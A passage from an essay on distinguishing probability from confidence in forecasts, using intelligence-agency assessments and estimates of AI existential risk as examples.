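Ranges appeal to people largely because they want to express both a probability and their confidence in it. Friedman and his co-author Richard Zeckhauser define probability as the chance that a statement is true, and confidence as how sound a basis an analyst has for judging that chance. Most people would give a fair coin a 50 percent chance of heads with high confidence. MichaelDickens also gives a 50 percent chance to existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, but in a list of estimates described as "poorly-thought-out, weakly-endorsed".

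Official reports often blur the difference between how likely a claim is and how good the evidence for it is. In 2017, the CIA and FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win the US presidential election, while the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". Readers could not tell whether the agencies disagreed about the likelihood or the evidence.

Friedman and Zeckhauser divide confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions vary, and how far new information could move the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI forecasts do badly on the first two. The third matters when deciding whether to wait, because waiting is more attractive when evidence that could change the estimate is expected.

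Ruth can report all of this and still give a single number. She can say 10 percent and add that the evidence is thin, that informed people's estimates range from far below 1 percent to well above 20, and that she doesn't expect to learn much by 2030. A listener who hears only "1 to 20 percent" can't tell whether she is describing her own doubts, the spread of other people's opinions, or how much she expects her estimate to change.
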